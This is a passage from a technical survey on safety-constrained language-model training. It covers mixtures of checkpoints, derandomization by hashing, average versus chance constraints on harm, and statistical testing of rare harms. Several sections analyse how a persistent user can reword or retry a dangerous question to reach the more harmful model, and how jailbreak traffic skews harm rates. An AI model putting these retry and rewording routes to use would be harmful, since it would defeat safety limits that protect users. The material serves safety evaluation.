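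*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) avoids the storage problem for gradient boosting, which builds a classifier by adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. Iterate t is the first t trees, so the final model contains every earlier iterate and the mixture needs no extra memory. To run the uniform mixture, the system draws a number t for each input and adds up the outputs of the first t trees. Cruz and colleagues found that the last iterate, which uses all the trees, gave results similar to the mixture's on an income dataset and a bank-fraud dataset, though only the mixture has the theoretical guarantee.

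Language-model training overwrites the old parameters at each step, so the final model doesn't contain the earlier ones. A developer can still save some storage by freezing the main network and training only a small set of added weights, known as an adapter. The checkpoints then share one large network and differ only in their adapters.

### Copying the mixture into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another system's output. To copy a mixture, the developer draws a member for each training prompt according to the weights, has that member write the whole response, and trains the student on the results. The ordinary next-token loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the mixture's, so a student with enough capacity and data would behave like the mixture.

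This works because a single policy can reproduce everything a mixture does on average. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) gives the general version. Let d_i(s, a) be how often policy i reaches state s and takes action a there, and let d_i(s) be how often it reaches s at all. The mixture's frequencies are the weighted averages of its members', and the following policy reproduces them:

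π(a | s) = Σ p_i d_i(s, a) / Σ p_i d_i(s)

For a language model, the state is the text so far, so the weights in the formula change as the response grows. Suppose A begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" 80% of the time and B only 10% of the time. Before the first word, A has a weight of 0.25 and B has 0.75. After "Sure", A's weight rises to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 73%, because A probably wrote that word. When choosing the next word, a correct student therefore gives A's probabilities a weight of about 73% and B's about 27%.

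Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities with fixed weights of ¼ and ¾ would not reproduce the mixture, because it is equivalent to choosing a model at random for each token with those weights. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives the mathematical reason. Even if a mixture's weights converge to the best ones, the policy with averaged action probabilities may not converge to the best policy, because total reward is neither convex nor concave in those probabilities.

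Distillation works only if the student's context includes everything that one random draw covers. The student can therefore copy a draw made for each conversation, but it can copy one made for each user only if its context includes that user's earlier conversations. It must also sample tokens at the temperature used in training, because always picking the most likely token tends to drop the less common behaviour.

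A student never matches the mixture perfectly. By a standard inequality, if the KL divergence between the mixture's responses and the student's averages K per prompt, their harm rates differ by at most √(K/2). Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points would require K to be at most 0.000002, which is far lower than training on long responses can realistically achieve. The developer therefore has to measure the student's harm rate directly.

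*Mix&Match* (2018), which trains agents in stages of increasing complexity, uses a similar loss while a complex policy replaces a simpler one. The agent acts on a mixture of the two, and the loss pulls the complex policy towards the simple one in the situations the agent encounters. The pull is proportional to 1 − α, where α is the weight on the complex policy, so it disappears once α reaches 1 and the agent uses only the complex policy.

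Averaging the checkpoints' parameters takes less compute than distillation but has no such target. A falling distillation loss means the student is getting closer to the mixture, whereas no similar quantity measures how close an averaged network is. The network with two hidden units in the previous section lost its function completely when averaged with an equivalent copy. If two checkpoints are very close together and the cost varies smoothly between them, the difference between the averaged network's cost and the mixture's shrinks with the square of the distance between the checkpoints. But checkpoints that close behave almost identically, so mixing them gains little.

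### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

A company can also keep both models and assign requests to them by a fixed rule. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) examines how closely such a rule can match a random one. The paper considers a classifier that answers yes to input x with probability f(x). Assigning requests fits this description, with "yes" meaning that A responds and f(x) equal to ¼ for every request. The rule only has to preserve chosen rates, such as the share of false positives in a group, rather than match f on each input, so a mixture's harm rate is a natural application.

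No fixed rule can succeed if a single input is too common. For some rate, every deterministic rule is wrong by at least

max over x of Pr(x)·min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}

where Pr(x) is the share of the traffic that consists of x. If one prompt makes up 20% of requests, the mixture sends a quarter of those to A, which is 5% of all traffic. A fixed rule has to send either all of them or none, so it misses A's share of this prompt by at least 5 percentage points of the traffic.

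Thresholding is the standard method. The rule answers yes whenever f(x) is above ½. Its error on any rate is at most

E[min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}]

which is small if f is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A mixture's weights usually are not. With f(x) = ¼ everywhere, thresholding sends every request to B and loses the mixture's gain in helpfulness. With weights of 51% on A and 49% on B it would send everything to A, at four times the harm limit. A larger variety of requests doesn't help, because the rule makes the same choice for all of them.

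A hash function turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The system hashes the request to one of k equally likely numbers, scales that number to lie between 0 and 1, and sends the request to A if the result is at most f(x). For A and B, about a quarter of distinct requests go to A, and a repeated request always goes to the same model. Hashing a conversation's identifier instead of its text would keep the whole conversation with one model.

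Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta require only that the hash treat any two different inputs as if it had drawn their numbers independently. The developer may first sort inputs into clusters and hash the cluster, so that everything in a cluster gets the same number. If P(c) is the share of inputs in cluster c, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of hash function, the error on each of m rates is less than

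1/(2k) + √( (m/δ) · Σ_c P(c)² · E[1/(2k) + f(x)(1 − f(x)) | c] )

The terms with k come from rounding and vanish as the number of hash values grows. The rest of the bound is small if f is close to 0 or 1, as with thresholding, or if no cluster holds much of the traffic. For f(x) = ¼, a million equally common clusters, one rate and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.19 percentage points.

The bound covers the worst possible rate, and a direct calculation for harm gives a better figure. Let q(x) be the share of request x in the traffic, and let h_A(x) and h_B(x) equal 1 if the model's response to x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Hashing gives the right harm rate on average over hash functions, with variance

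p(1 − p)·Σ q(x)²·(h_A(x) − h_B(x))²

If A is harmful on 4% of a million equally common requests and B on none, the standard deviation of total harm is about 0.009 percentage points, so the total would almost always be very close to 1%. The total can be much further from 1% when a few requests are very common. If one jailbreak prompt made up 3% of the traffic and caused three-quarters of A's harm, the hash would send all of it to one model. Total harm would be about 3.25% if that model were A and about 0.25% if it were B, and would average 1% only across different choices of hash function.

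Variable binning is designed for mixtures of a few deterministic models. It gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one segment per model, with lengths equal to the mixture weights. With weights of ¼ and ¾, A gets the inputs in a quarter of the range and B gets the rest. Each cluster has its own random shift, so the segments start at a different place in each, wrapping round from 1 to 0. The error bound is the same as for hashing but without the rounding terms:

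√( (m/δ) · Σ_c P(c)² · E[f(x)(1 − f(x)) | c] )

Variable binning usually sends inputs with similar scores in the same cluster to the same model, and it can work with far fewer clusters. However, the theoretical bound is weak with so few. With 25 equal clusters, one rate, f(x) = ½ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 45 percentage points, so the support for variable binning comes from experiments.

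Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta ran those experiments on six datasets, with mixtures of three to eight linear models. One task was to catch as many true positives as possible at four false-positive rates while keeping the rates for a protected group within 0.01 of everyone else's. The methods differed most on the Law School dataset, where the classifier predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam. On the training data, thresholding missed the mixture's objective by 0.118, hashing by 0.004 and variable binning by less than 0.001. The objective is the sum of four true-positive rates, so thresholding was off by an average of about 0.03 per rate. Thresholding also changed the fairness measure by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the other two methods.

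Thresholding did poorly on three of the six datasets but well on some others. On COMPAS it came within 0.002 of the mixture on the test data, closer than hashing at 0.005. Variable binning was less reliable in a second task, which required predicted values to have the same distribution in a protected group as in the whole population. On comments from Wikipedia talk pages, its fairness measure differed from the mixture's by up to 0.18 on the test data, compared with 0.01 for hashing.

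The Law School results also qualify the earlier advice to use the best single iterate. The hashed mixture brought the true-positive rate for Black students much closer to the overall population's than the best deterministic iterate did. That problem had 24 constraints, and a single checkpoint is less likely to satisfy so many at once.

### Treating similar requests alike

Hashing preserves overall rates by giving different answers to inputs that are almost the same, which Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta describe as a lack of "orderliness". A randomized classifier is the least orderly because it can give different answers to the same input. Hashing always gives the same input the same answer, but it may give different answers to two inputs that differ by a single space. Thresholding is the most orderly and, for many mixtures, the least accurate.

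Their example is a spam filter that is right 99% of the time. If it decides at random, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of one message and expect a few to get through. A hashed filter makes the same decision on every identical copy, but the spammer can vary the spacing to get a new decision. Likewise, a user whose dangerous question went to B could reword it ten times and would have a 94% chance of reaching A at least once.

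Larger clusters reduce this problem because every variant in a cluster gets the same hash value. But they make the aggregate rates less accurate, since all requests in a cluster go to the same member of the mixture. Someone also has to decide which requests count as similar.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, make the trade-off precise. They start with a distance d(x, x′) between inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, and call a classifier metric-fair if nearby inputs have nearly the same chance of a yes:

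|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·d(x, x′) + β

For a deterministic rule drawn from a family of rules, the left side is the probability that the two inputs get different answers. They prove that hashing without suitable clusters can be almost as unfair as possible under this definition. In their worst case, f is close to ½ everywhere, and any two inputs, however similar, get different answers about half the time.

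The opposite extreme is to draw one threshold r and answer yes to every input with f(x) ≥ r. This preserves α and β exactly. The rates are right on average over draws of r, but any single draw can be far off. If f(x) = ¼ for every request, there is a ¼ chance that A answers all of them and a ¾ chance that B does, so harm would be either 4% or zero.

Wu and colleagues combine the two ideas with a locality-sensitive hash, which puts two inputs in different buckets with a probability equal to their distance. A second, ordinary hash then gives each bucket its own threshold. Nearby inputs therefore usually share a threshold. Having many buckets keeps the overall rates accurate if no bucket is too large. The method raises α by at most ½ and β by a small ε, which shrinks as the number of possible thresholds grows. In their worked example, with α = 1, β = 0 and 500 thresholds, there is at least a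 75% chance that the chosen rule gives both inputs the same answer in at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05.

The improvement is larger for a simple two-model mixture. With f(x) = ¼ everywhere, plain hashing sends two different requests to different models with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%. Locality-sensitive hashing multiplies this probability by the distance between the requests, so it is below 2% for requests 0.05 apart. If each of the ten rewordings were within 0.05 of the original, the chance that any of them reached A would fall from 94% to at most 12.5%.

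This protection depends on how distance is measured. Locality-sensitive hashes exist for several common measures, including cosine distance, which developers often use to compare numerical representations of texts. But prompts with similar wording can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a determined user can find rewordings that the measure treats as distant. Some inconsistency is also unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no finite family of deterministic rules can achieve β = 0 unless all its rules are trivial. A rule that gives both answers has a boundary, and it treats inputs just on either side of that boundary differently.

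*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes a different source of randomness, the noise that some classifiers add to an input to resist tampering. It fixes a set of noise samples in advance and uses the same set for every input. With enough samples, the resulting deterministic classifier very likely has a loss under attack close to the original's.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, offer a way to replace the mixture with a single classifier. They average the multipliers over the run, then train one more classifier with the multipliers fixed at those averages. They warn that accuracy may fall or the constraint may be slightly violated. In the 1,000-round run, the average multiplier is about 10.3, so retraining would produce B. The company would then have one compliant model, with a helpfulness of 0.6 instead of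 the mixture's 0.7.

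## What a limit on average harm does and does not promise

A mixture that sends a quarter of requests to A and the rest to B meets a 1% limit on harm because the limit applies to the average. If the company had promised that every model it deploys stays within 1%, deploying A would break that promise, since A's harm rate is 4%. If it had promised that no response would be harmful, it could deploy only B. A chance constraint is a weaker promise than a ban on all harm because it limits only how often harm exceeds a stated threshold.

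### When an average hides severe harm

In the A/B example, a response is either harmful or not. The average harm is the share of harmful responses, so a limit on the average is also a limit on frequency. The two limits differ when harm has degrees, or when the company counts affected users instead of responses.

In Safe RLHF, harmless responses have negative costs, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did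 not make it safer, because it already met that limit.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a harmless response counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. With this change, the number of unsafe responses fell during training. If the limit on this rectified cost is zero, mixing no longer helps a developer comply, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. A mixture therefore complies only if every policy in it does. Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model this safe may be impossible, and they aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

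A limit on average harm can allow severe harm on some prompts, even when no harm score is negative. Let Z ≥ 0 be the harm on a randomly chosen prompt, τ the threshold for unacceptable harm, and μ < τ the limit on the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves in Proposition 2.1 that, for any share α with ατ < μ, harm can average at most μ and still exceed τ on a share α of prompts. The proof sets Z slightly above τ with probability α and to zero otherwise.

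For example, take μ = 0.02, τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, so ατ = 0.005. If harm is 0.4 on one prompt in twenty and zero on the rest, the average is 0.02, which meets the limit, but 5% of prompts cause four times the unacceptable level of harm.

The average limit still restricts the share of prompts with harm above τ. By Markov's inequality, that share is at most μ/τ, which is 20% here. To guarantee a share of at most 5%, the developer could lower the average limit to 0.005. The bound holds only if harm cannot be negative. Otherwise, a few very safe responses could offset any number of bad ones.

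A chance constraint on responses still allows mixtures with a non-compliant member, because frequencies average just as costs do. If A exceeds the threshold on 4% of requests and B never does, the mixture exceeds it on 1%. A chance constraint also does not limit how far the harm can exceed the threshold. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) addresses this with first-order stochastic dominance, which compares two cost distributions at every threshold. A model passes if, for every threshold, its cost is no more likely to exceed that threshold than a cost drawn from the comparison distribution.

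The strictest guarantee covers every response. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a harm budget that shrinks as the model writes, and they heavily penalize any response that uses it up. They prove that an exact solution to this optimization problem is safe with probability one. Their practical version, which uses a trained critic to guide a search over possible continuations, does not always meet that guarantee. It produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3.

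### Fine-tuning under a chance constraint

Fine-tuning can undo a model's earlier safety training, so Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to it. They use 5,000 safety examples, each a prompt with a safe response. For each example, they measure the degradation Δ, which is how much the log-probability of the safe response has fallen since fine-tuning began. At Δ = 0.1, the response has become about 10% less likely. The constraint allows at most α = 5% of the examples to degrade by more than τ = 0.1.

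Gradient training cannot use this count directly, because an example's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the jump with a ramp:

max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ))

The ramp is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so its average is at least as large as the share of violations. Keeping the average below 5% therefore keeps the share of violations below 5%. At the paper's setting of β = 10, the ramp simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), and the constraint limits average degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Markov's inequality gave the same limit above. At these settings, a strict average limit with no safety compensation enforces the chance constraint.

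Let L be the loss on the new task and g the average of the ramp minus α. Training moves the parameters in the direction

−∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖²)

where κ sets how quickly g may approach zero. If the ordinary step −∇L is already safe enough, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise the formula makes the smallest correction that satisfies the safety condition. A primal-dual method builds up its multiplier from past violations, whereas this λ depends only on the current step. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, and small batches of examples add noise that can cause violations. Computing the second gradient also roughly doubles the time per step.

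Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on fine-tuning data in which half of the 1,000 examples were harmful. To measure harm, they collected responses to 700 dangerous prompts and calculated the share that a moderation model flagged. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Harm before | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, chance constraint | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, chance constraint |
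|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The method kept harm close to its starting level on all three models. It also did so on two text-classification tasks, where accuracy was at most about five points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model missed most of the possible gain in accuracy, though two rival methods that also kept its harm near the starting level produced no gain.

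However, the starting level was high. The constraint limits degradation relative to a reference model, so a Llama model that began at 79% could stay there and still satisfy it. The main comparison also doesn't test the method with an ordinary average limit instead of the chance constraint. The results therefore support the method as a whole but do not show how much of the benefit comes from the chance constraint.

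### How much each draw covers

For the A/B mixture, what counts as one case matters more than whether the limit is on an average or a frequency. Suppose each user sends 100 requests, and every request to A has an independent 4% chance of a harmful response. The company could choose randomly between A and B for each request, each conversation of ten requests, or each user.

With a fresh draw for each request, every response has a 1% chance of being harmful, so the chance of at least one in 100 is

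1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With one draw per user, only the quarter assigned to A are at risk:

¼ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 25%

| Unit of randomization | Average number of harmful responses | Users with at least one | Users with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 63% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | 1 | 58% | 3.4% |
| User | 1 | 25% | 14% |

All three rows meet the limit on average harm equally well. Drawing for each request or conversation would break a promise that at most 30% of users will ever see a harmful response. Drawing once per user would break a promise that at most 5% of users will see four or more, because each user assigned to A can expect four harmful responses and the rest can expect none.

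Whether it is safer to draw once per user or once per request therefore depends on how the harm builds up. If a single response causes most of the damage, as when a user follows dangerous medical advice, drawing once per user exposes fewer people. If the damage comes from repetition, as when a chatbot keeps encouraging a user's delusion, drawing once per user concentrates it on a quarter of users, while drawing per request spreads it more evenly but exposes more people to some harm.

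### Users who can try again

These figures apply to users who accept the first response they get. A user who wants a harmful response can keep asking, and each request brings a new random draw. Similarly, even if the randomized spam filter of Cotter and colleagues is 99% accurate, a spammer who sends 300 copies of a message has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

If A always answers a dangerous question and B always refuses it, a user who asks the A/B mixture ten times has a 94% chance of reaching A at least once, as mentioned earlier. Giving A less weight only means the user has to try more times, so for a persistent user with no limit on attempts, the mixture is as unsafe as its most harmful member. For a small weight p, about 3/p requests give a 95% chance of reaching A, so a weight of 1% means about 300 requests.

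Fixed assignment prevents this kind of retrying, because a user assigned to B never reaches A, however often they ask. But users assigned to A succeed at once and can keep asking, and someone who can open ten accounts gets ten draws and the same 94% chance. If the harm lies in the information itself, one user assigned to A can also pass the answer to everyone else.

### Whether a mixture is worse than a model that is already random

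The main defence of mixtures is that language models already sample their words at random. On this view, if a single model and a mixture both give harmful responses to 1% of requests, users have no reason to object to the mixture.

There is good evidence that retrying can produce harmful answers even when only a single model is deployed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

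The earlier distillation result strengthens the defence. A perfect student of the A/B mixture would be a single model with the same chance of harm as the mixture on each prompt. If the company picked A or B at random for each request, users could not tell the mixture from the student, so any objection to the mixture based only on what users receive would also apply to the student.

Two systems with the same average rate of harm can pose different risks on a given prompt. Suppose A always gives a harmful answer to 4% of requests and never to the others, while another model has a 1% chance of harm on every request. On A's dangerous requests, the mixture gives a harmful answer a quarter of the time, so ten attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one, compared with 10% for the other model. Many of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found were much rarer, appearing only after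 thousands of samples. Retrying can produce harm in both cases, but it can take far fewer attempts against a mixture.

The two averages are also equal for only one mix of requests. If dangerous requests grow from 4% of traffic to 8%, the mixture's harm rises from 1% to 2%, while the other model's stays at 1%. The comparison can change even if people ask about the same subjects and only their wording changes. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each question. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

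Another difference is what the developer knows. Before deploying the mixture, the company has measured A and knows that it breaks the limit. It can withdraw A, which would end all the harm in the example and lower helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.6. A developer whose single model meets the limit has no failing component to withdraw. This objection is limited, because a company that could deploy B but deploys any model with 1% harm also accepts avoidable harm for extra helpfulness. Keeping A separate also helps, because the company can switch it off without retraining.

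The objection is much stronger when the company draws once per user, because it then has a list of users whose expected harm is four times the limit. The 1% average describes those users' risk only before the draw. With a fresh draw for each request, a user faces the higher risk for only one response at a time. The defence works best when the company draws per request, as long as it has compared the risks on individual prompts as well as the averages.

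### Measuring the members or sampling the whole

The developer can test a mixture as a whole by sending it prompts, letting it draw a model for each one, and counting the harmful responses. Alternatively, the developer can measure A and B separately and take the weighted average.

Measuring the members separately is often more precise. With 10,000 responses from the whole mixture, the estimate of its 1% harm rate has a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. Splitting the same 10,000 responses evenly between A and B lowers this to 0.07, because all the uncertainty comes from A, which gets twice as many tests. Separate measurement also shows A's 4% harm rate, which the mixture's total would hide. If the weights change, the developer can recalculate the average without new tests.

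Tests on the whole system are still necessary because they can catch errors in the weights or in the software that makes the draw. They also cover conversations in which one model continues from text that the other wrote, which separate tests on single prompts do not.

The developer should test each prompt more than once. If policy A always fails on a prompt, policy B never does, and the mixture uses A 25% of the time, a single response misses the failure 75% of the time, while ten responses all miss it only 6% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds the same problem in single models. Its estimated failure rates were close to zero with few samples per prompt and settled at a higher level only with more samples.

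### How many tests a rare harm needs

If a harm occurs with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so if n tests find no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. For language models, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number of clean tests needed at 299 for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

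For a rare harm, the developer can test each member in proportion to its weight and record which one answered. If none of 30,000 responses shows the harm, and 7,500 of them came from A, the developer can be 95% confident that the mixture's rate is below 0.01%, but A's own rate could be as high as 0.04%. To show that every member's rate is below 0.01%, the developer needs 30,000 harm-free responses from each.

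A mixture whose harm rate equals the limit cannot reliably pass such a test. The A/B mixture has a true harm rate of 1%, so it would pass 299 tests in a row only 5% of the time. The developer therefore needs a margin, such as reducing A's weight to 20%, which lowers harm to 0.8% and helpfulness to 0.68. Even then, the developer would need about 14,000 responses to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that harm is below 1%.

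*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then tests it using an upper confidence bound. The developer chooses the maximum probability that the method returns an unsafe model. A developer could test a mixture in the same way, as long as the test prompts were not used to set the mixture's weights.

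These calculations assume independent tests. Kaur warns that related prompts carry less information than their number suggests, and a mixture that draws once per user creates the same problem. If a group of m responses has a correlation of ρ, the developer should divide the number of responses by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the A/B mixture, two responses to the same user have a correlation of about 0.03. With 100 responses per user, this correlation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 4, so 10,000 responses from 100 simulated users provide about as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

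Published results can also be unclear about whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four failures on 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. About 1.2% of prompts failed, but the card does not give the share of responses that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare harms. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the higher rate of harm, they multiply each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. A developer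 could apply it to each member and average the estimates according to each member's share of the mixture. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes by the model that judges the answers carry over into the estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also steers generation towards harmful text, but calculates rigorous bounds instead of estimates.

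### When the traffic changes

More tests do not help if the test prompts differ from the requests that users send. Kaur argues this with a case in which all the harm comes from one type of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all the real traffic. A test of any size could then show no harm, even though almost every real response was harmful. A clean test therefore places no limit on harm in deployment without some assumption that links test prompts to real requests.

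Kaur measured this gap by comparing two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity of about 0.18 to each other but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark is meant to represent.

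A developer can prepare for some changes by measuring each member separately on each type of request. If s is the share of traffic that A always answers harmfully and B never does, the mixture's harm is s/4. When s rises from 4% to 8%, the developer can bring harm back to 1% by halving A's weight to one-eighth, which lowers helpfulness to 0.65 if nothing else changes. This works only if the developer notices the shift and recognizes the type of request. The developer would not have measured a new jailbreak that works on A, and users who shared it could get harmful answers to up to 25% of their requests before anyone changed the weights.

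## Recovering one compliant model from the multipliers

A company can avoid most of the difficulties of a mixture by deploying a single model that meets the limit. The multipliers from training can help it find one. In a convex problem, averaging the iterates is enough. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but a large network can come close to the solution of a convex problem, which bounds how far a single trained model can exceed the limit.

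### Averaging in convex problems

*Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (Nedić and Ozdaglar, 2007) studies convex problems, where the cost is a convex function of the algorithm's choice and the reward is a concave function of it. The algorithm updates the multiplier in the usual way and returns the average of its iterates.

Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and reaches λ_k after k rounds with step size η. Each new multiplier is at least the old one plus η times the violation in that round. Adding up the rounds gives

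average violation ≤ λ_k/(ηk)

The earlier regret argument, with the comparison multiplier set to zero, gives a bound on the reward:

average reward shortfall ≤ ηG²/2

where G is again the largest possible violation. Because the problem is convex, both bounds also apply to the averaged solution itself.

With a fixed step size, the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/k but the reward error remains. With η proportional to 1/√k, both shrink at the rate 1/√k, which *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods* (2013) attributes to Nedić and Ozdaglar. Making both errors ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. The developer can calculate the violation bound from the current multiplier after every round and use it to decide when to stop.

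The bound is useful only if λ_k does not keep growing. To ensure this, Nedić and Ozdaglar rely on the Slater condition, which requires some solution to stay strictly below the limit. If a solution with reward R₀ stays below the limit by s, the best multiplier is at most (R* − R₀)/s, where R* is the best achievable reward. Checkpoint B has a reward of 0.6 and stays 0.01 below the limit, so the best multiplier is at most (0.7 − 0.6)/0.01 = 10. This is also the multiplier at which A and B tie. In *Convergence Analysis of Approximate Primal Solutions in Dual First-Order Methods*, Lu and Johansson (2015) later proved convergence rates for a wider class of convex problems.

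The A/B run would fit this theory if training directly set p, the probability of responding like A. Real training adjusts a network's weights, which a developer cannot simply average.

### The convex problem behind a neural network

Elenter and colleagues get around this by looking at a network's outputs instead of its weights. Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so the optimization problem would be convex if training could choose any function from inputs to outputs, not just those a given network can compute.

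Two further assumptions make this larger problem easy to solve through its multipliers. First, some function must satisfy every constraint by some margin, which rules out a duality gap. Second, the training objective must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Only one function then minimizes the Lagrangian at each multiplier, so a tie like the one between A and B cannot occur. At the best multipliers, that function solves the constrained problem and is therefore feasible.

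The network enters through an assumption of near-universality: for every function in the larger problem, some setting of the weights produces a network within a distance ν of it. A network with 1,000 hidden units has a smaller ν than one with 10. Let f be the trained network at its own best multipliers λ_p, let φ* be the solution over all functions, and let ℓ list the constraint values, with zero as the limit. Proposition 3.1 of the paper is then

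‖ℓ(f) − ℓ(φ*)‖² ≤ 2β_g · Mν(1 + ‖λ_p‖₁) · (1 + √(β_g/μ_g))²

M is the fastest rate at which the losses can change as the outputs change, and ‖λ_p‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. The other two constants, μ_g and β_g, are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the dual function in the relevant region. The dual function gives the best Lagrangian value at each multiplier.

The proof adds up two errors. Replacing a function with the network that approximates it changes the Lagrangian by at most e = Mν(1 + ‖λ_p‖₁). If the best network and the best function for the same multipliers have constraint values that differ by d, that difference raises the Lagrangian by at least d²/(2β_g), because the dual function's curvature is at most β_g. The rise cannot exceed e, so d is at most √(2β_g·e).

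The remaining error arises because the best multipliers for networks differ slightly from the best multipliers for functions. The two dual functions differ by at most e at λ_p, and the one for functions has curvature at least μ_g, so the two sets of multipliers are at most √(2e/μ_g) apart. Constraint values change at most β_g times as fast as the multipliers, so this difference adds an error of at most β_g√(2e/μ_g). Squaring the sum of the two errors gives the bound above.

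Since φ* is feasible, the bound also restricts how far the network can exceed any limit. The possible excess shrinks with the square root of ν, so reducing it tenfold requires an approximation a hundred times better.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

A developer can check on paper whether the losses are convex in the outputs. It is also easy to find a function that meets many safety limits with room to spare, since a language model that refuses everything usually stays far below them. The paper requires a somewhat stronger condition, that this function also have lower constraint values than the trained network.

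The near-universality constant ν is much harder to find. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that determining it is generally not straightforward, although a large enough network can make it as small as desired. The proofs behind such results show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them.

The curvature μ_g depends on how distinct the constraints are at the ideal solution, which the developer does not know. If two constraints nearly duplicate each other there, μ_g is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. The paper also derives a version of the bound in terms of more basic constants. This version grows roughly as the multipliers to the power of 1.5. Raising their sum from 1 to 9 can make the bound about 11 times larger. Strict limits tend to have large multipliers, so the guarantee is weakest where compliance reduces reward the most.

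The result applies to the best multipliers, but not necessarily to the last ones. For a real run, Elenter and colleagues prove a similar bound for the iterate whose multipliers have the best dual value. This bound has an extra term for the step size and another for incomplete training. A developer can shrink the first by taking smaller steps, but cannot directly measure the second.

Their COMPAS experiment, in which 85% of the later iterates broke some limit, supports the prediction that larger capacity leads to smaller violations. But they varied capacity by compressing the input data with a fixed random projection, which also removes information the network could have used, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of network size.

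### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, apply the same argument to language models. The KL penalty supplies the curvature that the argument needs. Over the space of all policies, exactly one policy is best at each multiplier:

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

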